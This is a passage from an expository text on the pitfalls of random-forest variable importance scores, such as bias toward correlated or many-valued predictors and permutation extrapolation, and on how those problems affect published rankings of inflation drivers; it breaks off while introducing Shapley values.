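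When predictors carry nearly the same information, one can also reduce another's score to zero. In *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees*, Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues (2013) proved that split-based importance is zero only for irrelevant predictors if data are unlimited and the computer picks the predictor for each split completely at random. An ordinary forest instead compares several predictors at each split and takes the best. Suppose one predictor determines the outcome and a second is a slightly noisy copy of it. If the computer compares both at every split, it always chooses the first, and the copy scores zero although it would forecast almost as well by itself. If we add a third, useless predictor and the computer still compares only two at a time, the first is sometimes missing from the comparison, and the copy gets a positive score.

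The paper illustrates this with a forest that identifies a digit from the seven lights of a digital display. The scores always add up to 3.321, the total information the lights give about the digit, but the ranking depends on how many lights the computer compares at each split. When it picks one light at random, the top light scores 0.414 and the bottom light 0.368. When it compares all seven, they score 0.306 and 0.372, so the bottom light ranks higher. The score of the lower-right light falls from 0.221 to 0.120.

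### Predictors with many distinct values

Scores can also favour a predictor just because it takes many values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 observations of a yes-or-no outcome and five predictors. One predictor was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In a first set of 1,000 simulations, split-based importance strongly favoured the continuous predictor and the ones with many categories, even though no predictor was related to the outcome.

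The algorithm tries every possible cut, so a predictor with more possible cuts has more chances to look useful by luck. A predictor with two categories has only one possible cut, while one with four unordered categories has seven and one with twenty has more than half a million. In an inflation dataset, a 0/1 recession indicator would have one possible cut, while an oil price that took 300 different values would have 299.

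Permutation scores for the useless predictors averaged close to zero in these simulations, as they should. But the scores varied more from run to run for predictors with many categories, so a useless predictor could easily have the highest score in a single dataset. A second set of simulations tested how often this happened when the outcome depended only on the predictor with two categories. The table shows how often that predictor had the highest permutation score, first with R's randomForest package and then with cforest, a function from another R package.

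| Chance of a "yes" in the two categories | randomForest | cforest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With the weakest effect, randomForest did no better than picking one of the five predictors at random. The cforest function chose the predictor for each split with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories. It also trained each tree on a random subset of the data drawn without replacement, because drawing with replacement creates false associations, especially for predictors with many categories. Split-based importance did not identify the right predictor even with the strongest effect.

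Dividing permutation scores by their standard deviation, as randomForest does by default, raised the success rate slightly, from 93% to 96% for the strongest effect. But Bénard and colleagues call the practice questionable, since a useless predictor may have a standard deviation close to zero and so get a high score. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a correction to split-based importance that removes the advantage of predictors with many categories and takes little extra computing time.

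### Useless predictors that move with useful ones

A predictor can also score well because it is correlated with something that matters. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, generated an outcome from twelve predictors. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the other eight were independent. The outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus a little noise, with these weights:

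| Predictor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Predictor 4 has no weight, but it is correlated with predictors 1, 2 and 3, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.78. Predictor 5 has a weight of −5, but its correlation with the outcome is only −0.36. The algorithm compares predictors one at a time when it chooses a tree's first split. When it searched larger subsets of predictors, it chose predictor 4 for the first split more often than predictor 5. This advantage shrank further down the trees, because the algorithm had often already split on predictor 1 or 2. Over all splits, it still chose predictor 4 more often than predictor 8, which also has no weight but is independent of the other predictors.

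Bénard and colleagues simulated 200 predictors in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. Only one predictor in each group affected the outcome, and the one in the first group had twice the weight of each of the other four. They trained 300 trees on 1,000 observations and checked how often the five predictors that mattered had the five highest scores. With permutation scores calculated tree by tree, this never happened. In the results they print, the predictor with the double weight came first, and predictors from its group that had no effect took the next seven places. With the randomForestSRC version, which measures the error of the whole forest, the right five ranked highest 33% of the time.

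The effects in this simulation are additive, so permutation importance has a suitable large-sample target and would identify the right five variables with enough data, but a sample of 1,000 was too small. Monthly inflation data since 1960 contain fewer than 900 observations, which are not independent.

### Shuffling that creates impossible data

Shuffling one column can create impossible observations. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who left school before they were born. In an inflation dataset, shuffling might combine the expected inflation of 1980 with the interest rates of 2015. The forest has no training data near such a case, so its forecast is an extrapolation.

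In *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), Giles Hooker, Lucas Mentch and Siyu Zhou simulated data with ten independent predictors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the predictors plus a little noise. The first five predictors each had a weight of 1, and the other five had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They then introduced a correlation between the first two predictors. As it grew, those two ranked higher by permutation importance in machine learning models, although the rule that generated the data had not changed.

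Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test 50 times with 2,000 observations and compared the scores with twice the variance that each predictor explains beyond the others. When the first two predictors are unrelated, this benchmark is 0.167 for each, and every model's scores came close to it. When their correlation is 0.9, the benchmark falls to 0.033 because each mostly duplicates the other. But the permutation scores stayed near 0.167 for a linear regression and a neural network, and rose for a random forest.

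The regression and the network fitted the data almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, so poor forecasts do not explain their scores. Both models still gave each predictor a weight of about 1, so 0.167 correctly measures how much their forecasts depend on it. The forest had an $R^2$ of 0.85. Extrapolation can explain why its scores rose even higher, and the preference of trees for correlated predictors probably added to the rise.

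The size of the extrapolation error depends on the model. Borgonovo and colleagues also used data on house values in 506 districts of Boston, and fitted a regression that included products of pairs of predictors. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the regression's MSE by about 220, while ignoring all the predictors and always forecasting the mean would give an MSE of about 84. Shuffling it in a way that kept the cases realistic raised the MSE by only 0.72. A random forest's scores on the same data differed much less between the two kinds of shuffling. One likely reason is that a forest can't forecast outside the range of past outcomes, however unrealistic the shuffled case.

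Unrealistic cases also make scores approach their large-sample targets more slowly. In the switch simulation, the target for the strongly correlated pair was 0.64, but the scores reached only 0.24. Bénard and colleagues explain that the forest had to extrapolate into regions without training data, and that the resulting error grew sharply with the correlation.

### Remedies

Each of the main remedies measures something somewhat different from permutation importance. The table shows three methods applied to the rule in which inflation is the sum of expected inflation and wage growth, which have a correlation of 0.9, and to the exact copy.

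| Method | What the score for a predictor measures | Correlated pair | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling, complete forest | How much the fitted forest depends on it | 2 | 0.5 |
| Conditional shuffling | How much it adds to the other predictors | 0.38 | 0 |
| Drop-and-refit | How much worse a new forest does without it | 0.19 | 0 |

*Conditional shuffling* exchanges a predictor's values only among similar observations. Strobl and colleagues proposed this method for forests in 2008, using the forest's own splits to decide which observations are similar. To score expected inflation, the computer would swap inflation expectations among months with similar wage growth, so a month with high wage growth could not receive a very low expectation. Borgonovo and colleagues proved that, for squared errors and a perfect model, the resulting score is twice the variance the predictor explains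 beyond the others, even when predictors are correlated.

The 2008 paper explains the difference between ordinary and conditional permutation scores with a study of hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher death rates, because hospitals that treat sicker patients have more of both. Among hospitals with similarly sick patients, the relation disappears. If the data include the severity of patients' illnesses, the conditional score for complications will therefore be close to zero, while the ordinary score may be high.

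Another way to keep shuffled cases realistic is to predict the column of interest from the other predictors, shuffle only the prediction errors, and add them back. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still produce values outside the observed range, so they converted each predictor to a bell-curve scale before the shuffle and back afterwards. The new cases follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula, a standard model of how variables move together, describes the data. In the ten-predictor test, the method brought the scores of the regression and the neural network close to the benchmark of 0.033, but the forest's scores varied more.

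*Knockoffs* are artificial columns that imitate the real predictors and their correlations but add no information about the outcome. Statisticians invented them to choose predictors while limiting the proportion of false discoveries, by checking whether a real column does better than its imitation. Hooker and colleagues replaced a predictor's values with its knockoff instead of shuffling them. Good knockoffs are hard to make because they require knowing how the predictors are distributed. In the Boston regression, knockoffs lowered the score for the zoning variable from about 220 to 54, still far above the 0.72 from shuffling prediction errors.

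*Drop-and-refit importance* avoids artificial cases because the new forest trains and forecasts only on real observations. Its target is the variance that the predictor explains beyond the others. It is slow, since ranking the 508 predictors of Medeiros and colleagues once would require 508 additional forests. It can also be noisy. In the simulation with 200 predictors, a version that split the data into several parts never found the right five, although its large-sample target was correct.

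Bénard and colleagues developed the Sobol-MDA, a faster method with the same target. It keeps the original forest but ignores every split on the predictor being scored, merges the groups that only those splits had separated, and recalculates their averages from the training data. It found the right five predictors 90% of the time.

Conditional shuffling is also slow. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, report that it works well with up to about 500 observations but becomes impractical as samples grow. They suggest first testing whether ordinary shuffling is a problem in the data. Their test adds a column of unrelated random numbers and grows the forest. It then shuffles each predictor and measures how far the shuffled cases lie, on average, from the training observations in the groups where they land. A predictor's permutation score is suspect if shuffling it moves cases much further from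 the training data than shuffling the random column does.

In simulations with 500 observations and eight predictors, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for the correlated pair and a typical p-value above 0.5 for the independent predictors. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if shuffling the predictor were no more disruptive than shuffling the random column. The test also flagged two predictors with no linear correlation, the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which determine each other almost completely. In a third simulation, six predictors formed two correlated groups of three, and two more were independent. Ordinary shuffling ranked the independent predictors last, while conditional shuffling ranked them first.

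The test gives a warning but no replacement score. It also weakens as the number of predictors grows, because distances between observations become more alike. In samples of 50 to 150 observations, Foote and Krizanc found that it failed well before the number of predictors reached the thousands. An inflation forecaster with 508 potential predictors would have to condense them into fewer columns before using the test.

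### Equally accurate models that depend on different predictors

Even a perfect scoring method describes only the model it scores. In the copy example, the forecast $w \cdot x + (1 - w) \cdot \text{copy}$ is exactly right for any weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Shuffling $x$ raises the MSE by $2w^2$, which is 0 for a model that uses only the copy, 0.5 for one that uses both equally, and 2 for one that uses only $x$. The data give no reason to choose one of these models over another.

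To deal with this, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019) to calculate a predictor's importance in every model of a given type that forecasts almost as well as the best one. The result, which they call *model class reliance*, is a range instead of a single score. In the copy example the range for $x$ is 0 to 2, which means that some accurate models depend heavily on $x$ and others ignore it. If the range for oil prices ran from 1.5 to 2, every accurate model of that type would depend on them.

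Researchers call such disagreement between equally good models the Rashomon effect. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, compared two ways of reducing it. An analyst can average the scores of many models, or average their forecasts and score the combined model. They concluded that averaging the forecasts usually gives more accurate scores, because the combined model has a smaller error. This fits the simulation with 200 predictors, in which scoring the whole forest did better than scoring each tree. Model class reliance is still useful for a forest, because another kind of model may forecast inflation equally well with different predictors.

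### What all of these methods measure

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists several things people mean when they call a predictor irrelevant. They may mean that a fitted model's forecast doesn't change when the predictor does, that the predictor contains no information about the outcome beyond what the other predictors contain, or that the best forecast without it is as accurate as the best forecast with it. Permutation importance, conditional shuffling, knockoffs and drop-and-refit all address meanings like these, which concern prediction. The paper also lists a causal meaning, that setting the predictor to a different value would not change the outcome, and treats it as a separate question.

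More observations of the same kind would not make the scores measure causation instead of predictive usefulness. Conditional shuffling removes the influence of a common cause only if the dataset has a column for that cause. If nobody had recorded how ill the hospitals' patients were, the complication rate would still help to forecast the death rate and could get a high score from every method in this section.

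## Two published rankings of inflation drivers

Two studies used random forests to rank predictors of inflation, and the results look quite different. Kohlscheen ranked expected inflation first, using split-based importance, which adds up the reductions in error from splits on a predictor. Medeiros and colleagues used permutation importance, the rise in error after shuffling a predictor's values, and found that their forest relied most on price series, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing.

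### Six predictors for twenty economies

Kohlscheen works at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. He published his study in November 2021 and revised it in December 2022. It covers 2000 to mid-2021 in 20 countries with at least a million people and a GDP per head above $25,000. The data have 4,941 rows, one for each country and month. The target is the rise in consumer prices over three months, expressed as an annual rate. This rate averaged 1.87%, with a standard deviation of 3.20 percentage points.

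| Predictor | Measure |
|---|---|
| Expected inflation | Banks' forecasts for the next 12 months, from a monthly survey by the firm Consensus Economics |
| Past inflation | An earlier value of the target |
| Output gap | How far GDP is above or below its trend, estimated without later data |
| Oil price | Change over a year |
| Exchange rate | Change over a year in the currency's value against other currencies |
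| Global producer prices | Average factory-gate inflation in the United States, the euro area and China |

Kohlscheen deliberately kept the list short, choosing only variables with a firm basis in economic theory. This makes the ranking easy to read, but it covers only these six variables, so interest rates and wages could not appear in it, however useful they might have been.

In the main forest of 1,000 trees, expected inflation had the highest score, with past inflation close behind. Oil prices and global producer prices came next, and the output gap and the exchange rate scored lower. Splits on expected inflation therefore did the most to separate high-inflation rows from low-inflation rows. In the summary on the BIS website, Kohlscheen asks about the "key drivers of inflation" but describes expectations as "the most important predictor".

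The order changed somewhat with the target. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, expectations still came first, but oil fell below the output gap. Kohlscheen had no data on expected core inflation, so the forest used expectations for overall inflation. For inflation 12 months ahead, expectations came first and global producer prices second.

Kohlscheen also split the data by decade. Expectations were somewhat less important in 2011–2021 than in 2000–2010, oil was more important, and the exchange rate came last in both periods. Expectations could score lower in the later decade even if inflation responded to them just as strongly, because the trees would have had less variation to split on if banks' expectations varied less in those years.

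### Reading causes into the scores

Kohlscheen interprets the high score of past inflation as inertia in price setting, meaning that high inflation tends to persist. But in his appendix, a linear regression on past inflation alone gives a coefficient of −0.13, so high inflation tended to come before slightly lower inflation. With the other five predictors included, the coefficient is −0.46. The forest may have fitted a different pattern, but importance scores have no sign, so a high score for past inflation is equally compatible with inertia and reversal.

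The score for expectations may partly reflect lasting differences between countries. Banks expect low inflation in a country where inflation is always low, so a split on expectations also separates countries from one another. Kohlscheen left out columns identifying the country because they would have made the forecasts country-specific. He reports that the forest beats the simple models by more if he adds these columns and then drops the three or five countries that differ most from the rest. Including the country columns would probably have lowered the score for expectations.

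To show whether a predictor raised or lowered the forest's forecast, he plotted the forecast at different values of that predictor while holding the other five at their averages. As expected inflation went from −1% to 5%, the forecast rose by an average of 1.1 points for each extra point. The curve was steepest in the middle of the range. The forecast was 1.85% when expectations were 2% and 2.95% when they were 4%. The average slope was 1.37 in 2000–2010 and 0.75 afterwards.

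The curve for the output gap was far from a straight line. Most of the link with inflation appeared when the gap was below −1, and output above trend made little difference.

Kohlscheen calls this evidence "only suggestive" because it describes the data and does not rest on a structured econometric theory. The same reasoning applies to the ranking, which comes from the same forest. In a footnote, he still uses the output-gap curve to suggest a cause for the surge in inflation after 2021.

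### How accurate the forest was

Kohlscheen compared the forest with two simple models, a regression on past inflation alone and a linear regression on all six predictors. The table shows the forest's RMSE on held-out rows and how much lower it was than each simple model's.

| Target | Forest's RMSE | Reduction against past inflation alone | Reduction against linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
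| Current quarter | 0.567 | 27% | 8% |
| 6 months ahead | 0.553 | 24% | 10% |
| 12 months ahead | 0.429 | 26% | 14% |

The main ranking comes from the exercise in the first row. This exercise measures how well the forest fits rather than how well it forecasts, because the predictors come from the same quarter as the target. The model could not have forecast that quarter's inflation, since statistical offices publish a quarter's GDP only after it ends. Banks also answer the survey during the quarter, after some prices have already risen.

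The RMSEs seem to be in per cent per quarter, although the target is an annual rate. Past inflation alone explains only 1.7% of the variance of inflation, so that model's RMSE should be almost as large as the standard deviation of inflation, which is 3.20 points at an annual rate, or 0.80 per quarter. Its RMSE on its own training data is 0.794. The forest's RMSE of 0.567 is therefore about 2.3 percentage points at an annual rate, and the forest explains about half of the variance in the held-out rows. Because past inflation explains so little, the forest's 27% improvement on that model is roughly its improvement on a constant forecast. The 8% improvement on the linear regression better measures what the forest adds, and Kohlscheen takes it as a sign that nonlinear relations matter.

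Split-based importance is calculated from the training rows, which the forest fits much more closely than the held-out rows, with an RMSE of 0.337. The MSE fell from about 0.64 to 0.11 in the training rows but only to 0.32 in the held-out rows. Roughly two fifths of the error reduction in training therefore did not carry over to the held-out rows, but the importance scores include all of it. Fitted noise probably does not explain the order of the ranking, though, because Kohlscheen reports little change in a robustness check with shallower trees, which fit less noise.

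### Neighbouring rows that share data

Neighbouring months in Kohlscheen's data overlap, because each row measures a three-month price change, so his held-out rows may not be a true test.

| Row | Monthly price changes it includes |
|---|---|
| February | December, January, February |
| March | January, February, March |
| April | February, March, April |

Each tree leaves out a random third of the rows for testing. If a tree leaves out March, the probability that its training data include February, April or both is $1 - (1/3)^2 = 8/9$.

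A simple case shows how much a neighbour can help. Suppose monthly price changes are pure noise, each with variance 1, so nobody can predict one month from another. The March row is the sum of three of them and has variance 3. Now forecast March with the average of the February and April rows. The error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Jan} + \text{Mar} - \text{Dec} - \text{Apr})$$

which has variance 1. The average of the neighbours therefore explains two thirds of the variance of the March row, although inflation is completely unpredictable in this example.

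US data show the same effect. For 1990–2015, Medeiros and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between one month's inflation and the next month's. For inflation measured over twelve months, where consecutive values share eleven months, the correlation was 0.93.

The predictors don't include the date, but they change slowly, so a forest can often use them to identify neighbouring months. The oil price change over the year to March shares eleven of its twelve months with the change over the year to February. All 20 countries also have the same oil and global producer price figures in a given month. If France's row for March 2009 is in the training data, a tree can use those two columns to group Germany's row for that month with it. Some of the importance of oil and producer prices may therefore come from identifying the month, and with it whatever was happening to prices everywhere.

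*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) supports this concern for time series in general. It explains that random splitting puts future observations in the training data, so the model fills in missing values instead of forecasting.

According to *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023), however, random hold-outs are valid for models that forecast a series from its own past, provided that the errors are independent of one another. They fail when the errors are correlated, which is very likely with overlapping three-month changes. The remedy is to leave a gap in the training data on each side of the test observation. With Kohlscheen's data, a gap of two months on each side would remove all the overlap in the target.

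Kohlscheen's rows also follow several countries over time, which economists call panel data. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, call a random split of such rows "always problematic". Their concern is *data leakage*, in which a model learns from information it would not have when making a real prediction. They recommend holding out the latest years for forecasting, and whole countries or regions for estimating values in places without data.

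They measured the effect with 480 models of income in 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. In one task, a random forest predicted whether a county's income per head would fall. They scored it by the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a county where income fell than to one where it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Forests with leakage, caused by random splitting or by predictors from the same year, had an average AUC of 0.759, compared with 0.708 for forests without it. In forecasts of the level of income, leakage lowered the mean squared error of another tree-based method by more than 17%.

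These figures do not transfer directly to inflation, and we cannot use them to estimate how much leakage there was in Kohlscheen's study. But leakage probably helps the forest more than the linear regression, because a regression with seven coefficients has little capacity to memorise neighbouring rows. Leakage could therefore account for some of the 8% gain.

The results at longer horizons do not settle the matter. Kohlscheen describes no other way of holding out data for them, and the forest's RMSE fell from 0.567 for the current quarter to 0.429 for 12 months ahead, although forecasts usually get worse as the horizon grows. The errors of the two simple models also fell, so the target was probably smoother at the longer horizons, perhaps because it covered more than three months. Neighbouring rows would then overlap even more, which might be one reason the forest's advantage over the linear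 regression grew to 14%.

Split-based scores do not use held-out rows, so a different test would not change the ranking. The overlap still reduces the evidence behind it, because the 4,941 rows contain only about 1,650 separate three-month periods, and a group of nine rows could be nine consecutive months in one country.

### Hundreds of predictors for one economy

A safer test is to train the model on past data and forecast what comes next, then move forward in time and repeat. *Forecasting* (2020) describes this method, called rolling-origin evaluation, and notes that it uses data less efficiently than cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Rolling-origin evaluation also needs a long series.

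Medeiros and colleagues published one of the rankings, using 672 months of US data from the FRED-MD database. They moved the training window forward by one month for each of the 312 test months. The windows contained about 350 months for forecasts up to 2000 and about 480 afterwards. They trained a separate forest for each of the 12 monthly horizons in each test month, or 3,744 forests in total. The target was inflation in a single month, so neighbouring observations did not overlap. They also added up the monthly forecasts to predict inflation over the next three, six and twelve months, which made 15 horizons in all.

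They compared each model with a *random walk*, which forecasts that inflation in any future month will equal this month's. An error ratio of 0.73 means the model's RMSE was 27% lower than the random walk's.

| Model | Average over 15 horizons | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead | Total over next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Regression on past inflation | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
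| Adaptive LASSO | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Ridge regression | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Ridge regression and the adaptive LASSO are linear models that penalise large coefficients. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero but seldom all the way, so it keeps nearly all the predictors. The adaptive LASSO removes most of them.

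The forest had the lowest RMSE at 11 of the 15 horizons. Its lead was clearest for total inflation over the next twelve months and small for single months, where ridge regression was one to three hundredths behind on average. The researchers also used a statistical test to find the set of models that could plausibly be the best, which included the forest at all 15 horizons and ridge regression at 14. The forest's lead was larger in recessions, but only 34 of the 312 test months fell in one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Naghi, O'Neill and Zaharieva (2024), in *The benefits of forecasting inflation with machine learning*, later replicated the main results.

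Two hybrid models helped explain the forest's advantage. One ran linear regressions on the variables used in the trees' splits and had an average ratio of 0.77. The other grew a forest using only the variables selected by the adaptive LASSO and had a ratio of 0.75. Both did worse than the full forest, so Medeiros and colleagues concluded that the forest's variable selection and nonlinearity both mattered.

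### Resampling in blocks

The accuracy figures come from months after each training window, but the importance scores come from inside the windows, because Medeiros and colleagues calculated permutation importance on the out-of-bag months. Ordinary resampling draws single months, so a tree that leaves out June 1985 will often have both May and July in its training data. Drawing blocks of consecutive months leaves gaps of consecutive months, so most out-of-bag months, all except those at the edges of a gap, are not next to a training month.

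*The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020) explains that out-of-bag permutation scores are reasonable for forecasts one period ahead if the model includes enough past values of the target, because the errors are then unlikely to be correlated over time. At longer horizons, correlated errors could distort the scores. Resampling in blocks reduces this problem. The paper also calculates the scores on a later period that no tree has seen, which avoids it.

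*A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* (2025) warns that resampling, even in blocks, can misrepresent the data if distant months are related, as they are when inflation stays high for a decade. Growing every tree on the full series would avoid this, but the trees would then be too similar for averaging to help much. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), which describes the same block method, notes that statisticians have developed the theory of random forests only for independent observations, so there is little theory to rely on here.

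### Which groups of predictors mattered

Medeiros and colleagues had too many scores to print, covering 508 columns, 12 horizons and 312 windows. They sorted the columns into ten groups, averaged the scores over all the windows, and rescaled them to sum to one at each horizon. They did the same for ridge regression and the adaptive LASSO, but instead of permutation scores they used the average size of each predictor's coefficient multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation.

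| Group | Series in the database list | Among the most important for the forest | Among the most important for ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | 32 | yes | yes |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | yes | |
| Prices | 21 | yes | yes |
| Output and income | 17 | | |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 14 | | |
| Money and credit | 14 | | |
| Housing | 10 | yes | |
| Stock market | 5 | | |
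| Past values of inflation | 1 | | yes |
| Summary factors | 4 | | |

The list has 135 series in its first eight groups, and the researchers used the 122 with complete data.

Group size may explain part of the result. The forest's four highest-scoring groups include the three largest, and a tree has more chances to split on a group with more columns. Housing has only ten series, so its high score is harder to attribute to size.

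Medeiros and colleagues shuffled one column at a time, then combined the scores for each group, apparently by adding them. Shuffling each group's columns together, as *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) proposes, could have given a different ranking.

The forest and ridge regression had similar errors but relied on quite different groups of variables. Ridge regression relied on past inflation, prices and employment. Medeiros and colleagues compare this to a *Phillips curve*, which links inflation to its own past and to the state of the labour market. The forest gave much less importance to past inflation. They suggest that it used the inflation rates of separate price categories instead, and so resembled an unusual Phillips curve. This is plausible because the price series include consumer price indices without food, without shelter and without medical care, which contain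 much the same information as overall inflation. Part of the difference between the two rankings therefore comes from which columns represent past inflation. Some of the rest may come from measuring importance by coefficient size for ridge regression and by shuffling for the forest.

The stock market and the summary factors had little importance in any of the three models. The researchers suspect the summary factors combine too many series to be useful.

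The forest's leading groups stayed much the same across the 12 horizons, while those of the adaptive LASSO changed. For forecasts one month ahead in 1990–2000, the adaptive LASSO selected mainly price indices, but for twelve months ahead it selected unfilled orders for durable goods and housing starts in the Midwest. After 2000, oil prices became one of its main predictors for one month ahead. The individual series that the forest used also changed between the two periods, so the stability applies only to the groups.

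Averaging over 312 windows hides changes of this kind. The windows also provide less confirmation than 312 separate samples would, because each shares all but about a month of its data with the next. Even the last window started in the mid-1970s, so every forest trained on the high inflation of the late 1970s and early 1980s. The ranking therefore reflects those years, although the test months start in 1990.

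Medeiros and colleagues advise anyone who only wants a forecast to choose the most accurate models and worry less about which variables they select. For anyone interested in the mechanisms behind prices, they write that "careful identification schemes should be considered", which they leave to other research. In economics, *identification* means separating the effect of one variable from everything else that changes with it. They add that the forest's choice of price series may still give some insight into price dynamics and be useful in research on those mechanisms.

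### Why the two rankings are not comparable

| | Twenty economies | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Price change over three months | Price change over one month |
| Training data | 2000 to mid-2021 | Windows within 1960–2015 |
| Horizon of the main ranking | Current quarter | 1 to 12 months ahead |
| Predictors | 6 | 508 |
| Score | Split-based, on training rows | Permutation, on out-of-bag months |
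| What the scores rank | Single variables | Groups of columns |

The largest obstacle is that each forest lacked the other's main predictors. The US database used by Medeiros and colleagues has no survey of expected inflation, so expectations could not appear in their ranking. Bond yields partly reflect the inflation that investors expect, so some of that information may show up under interest rates. Kohlscheen's data had no columns for interest rates, employment or housing, and the output gap covers the labour market only indirectly.

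Some predictors appear in both studies under different headings. Oil was a separate variable for Kohlscheen and one of 21 price series in the US list. Past inflation came second in Kohlscheen's ranking, while much of the same information probably fell under "prices" in the US list.

In Kohlscheen's forest, fitted to six variables for 20 economies from 2000 to mid-2021, splits on expected inflation removed the most training error. In the forests that Medeiros and colleagues used to forecast US inflation up to a year ahead, shuffling columns on prices, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing reduced out-of-bag accuracy the most. To compare expected inflation with housing as a predictor, a researcher would have to put both in the same forest, for the same country and horizon, and score them in the same way.

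## Later forecasting studies with other scores, models and countries

Some later studies compute several importance scores for one model, or fit several models to the same data, which makes it easier to find out why two variable rankings differ.

### Scoring what changes a coefficient

In a regression such as the Phillips curve, a single coefficient gives the rise in inflation that goes with a given rise in economic activity. Economists have long argued about whether that coefficient has changed. Philippe Goulet Coulombe's *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* introduces a model, the Macroeconomic Random Forest, that uses a forest to work out how the coefficients of a small regression change over time:

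$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = F(S_t)$$

$y_t$ is the target and $X_t$ is a short list of predictors, such as past inflation and an index of economic activity. $S_t$ is a long list of other series, which the forest $F$ uses to set the coefficients $\beta_t$ for month $t$. Each final group in a tree contains a small regression instead of an average. For example, a tree might split on housing construction and give activity a coefficient of 0.5 in months when construction is booming and 0 in all others.

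The regression also changes what an importance score measures. Ordinary forests are inefficient at capturing linear effects, and Goulet Coulombe describes high scores for past values as a symptom of this. In his model, the regression captures the linear effects, so the splits can find other patterns.

He calculates three scores for each series in $S_t$. All three shuffle the series and leave the trees as they are.

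| Score | Data used | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bag | Observations that a tree did not see | Rise in forecast error |
| Later data | Mid-2007 to the end of 2014, after the training period | Rise in forecast error |
| Coefficient | Observations that a tree did not see | Change in one coefficient |

A series that helped forecast inflation in the 1970s but not after 2007 would have a high out-of-bag score and a low later-data score. The later-data score covers only seven and a half years, which included a financial crisis and a slow recovery. Goulet Coulombe says this score identifies the variables that helped in one particular forecasting exercise.

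The coefficient score can differ from the other two because it ignores forecast errors. In the housing example, shuffling the construction series gives some months the wrong coefficient, 0 instead of 0.5 or the reverse. This moves the forecast by one percentage point if the activity index is 2 that month, but has no effect if the index is 0. Housing could therefore score high for its effect on the coefficient and low for its effect on accuracy if the index was close to 0 in most months.

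For monthly US inflation, the time trend, building permits and housing starts were among the series that stood out across the scores. The coefficient scores show that the trend mattered mostly for the regression's constant and the persistence of inflation, while the housing series mattered for the coefficient on activity. Goulet Coulombe concludes that inflation responded to activity when the housing market was booming. Earlier research had found that adding housing permits to a Phillips curve as an ordinary predictor did not fix its poor forecasts. Housing was also among the leading groups in the forests of Medeiros and colleagues, but their permutation scores could not show whether it helped by changing the effect of another variable.

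He also fitted a more traditional Phillips curve, with recent inflation, the unemployment gap and import prices. Measures of activity mattered most for the unemployment coefficient. One of them, capacity utilisation (the share of productive capacity in use), had a correlation of 0.81 with the coefficient. The trend and the latest inflation figures mattered most for the weight on recent inflation.

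These rankings are less reliable for individual series than for groups. US databases contain more than twenty labour-market series that can substitute for one another. There is only one time trend, and a setting in the algorithm makes it available at more splits, which probably raises its score.

He trained the model on data up to 1995, 2007 and 2019 to test how the choice of period affected the results. The model trained to 1995 predicted that inflation would respond to unemployment around 2000 and 2008 about as strongly as in the 1970s. The model trained to 2019 estimated a much weaker response, close to zero after the 2008 crisis. All three gave similar estimates for the years before 1995. The link between the strength of this response and the series that determined it had changed, so a ranking of variables based on the earlier data might not have applied later.

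### Dividing one forecast among its predictors

Shapley values take their name from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In forecasting, the predictors are the players, and the winnings are the gap between one forecast and the model's average forecast. A predictor's share is the amount it changes the forecast when we add it to the predictors already known, averaged over every possible order of adding the predictors.

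Write $f(K)$ for the average forecast when we know only the predictors in the set $K$ and average over the values of the rest. With $n$ predictors in total, the Shapley value of predictor $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{K \not\ni k} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(K \cup \{k\}) - f(K)\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over every set $K$ that leaves out $k$, and $|K|$ is the number of predictors in the set. With two predictors there are only two orders, each with a weight of one half.

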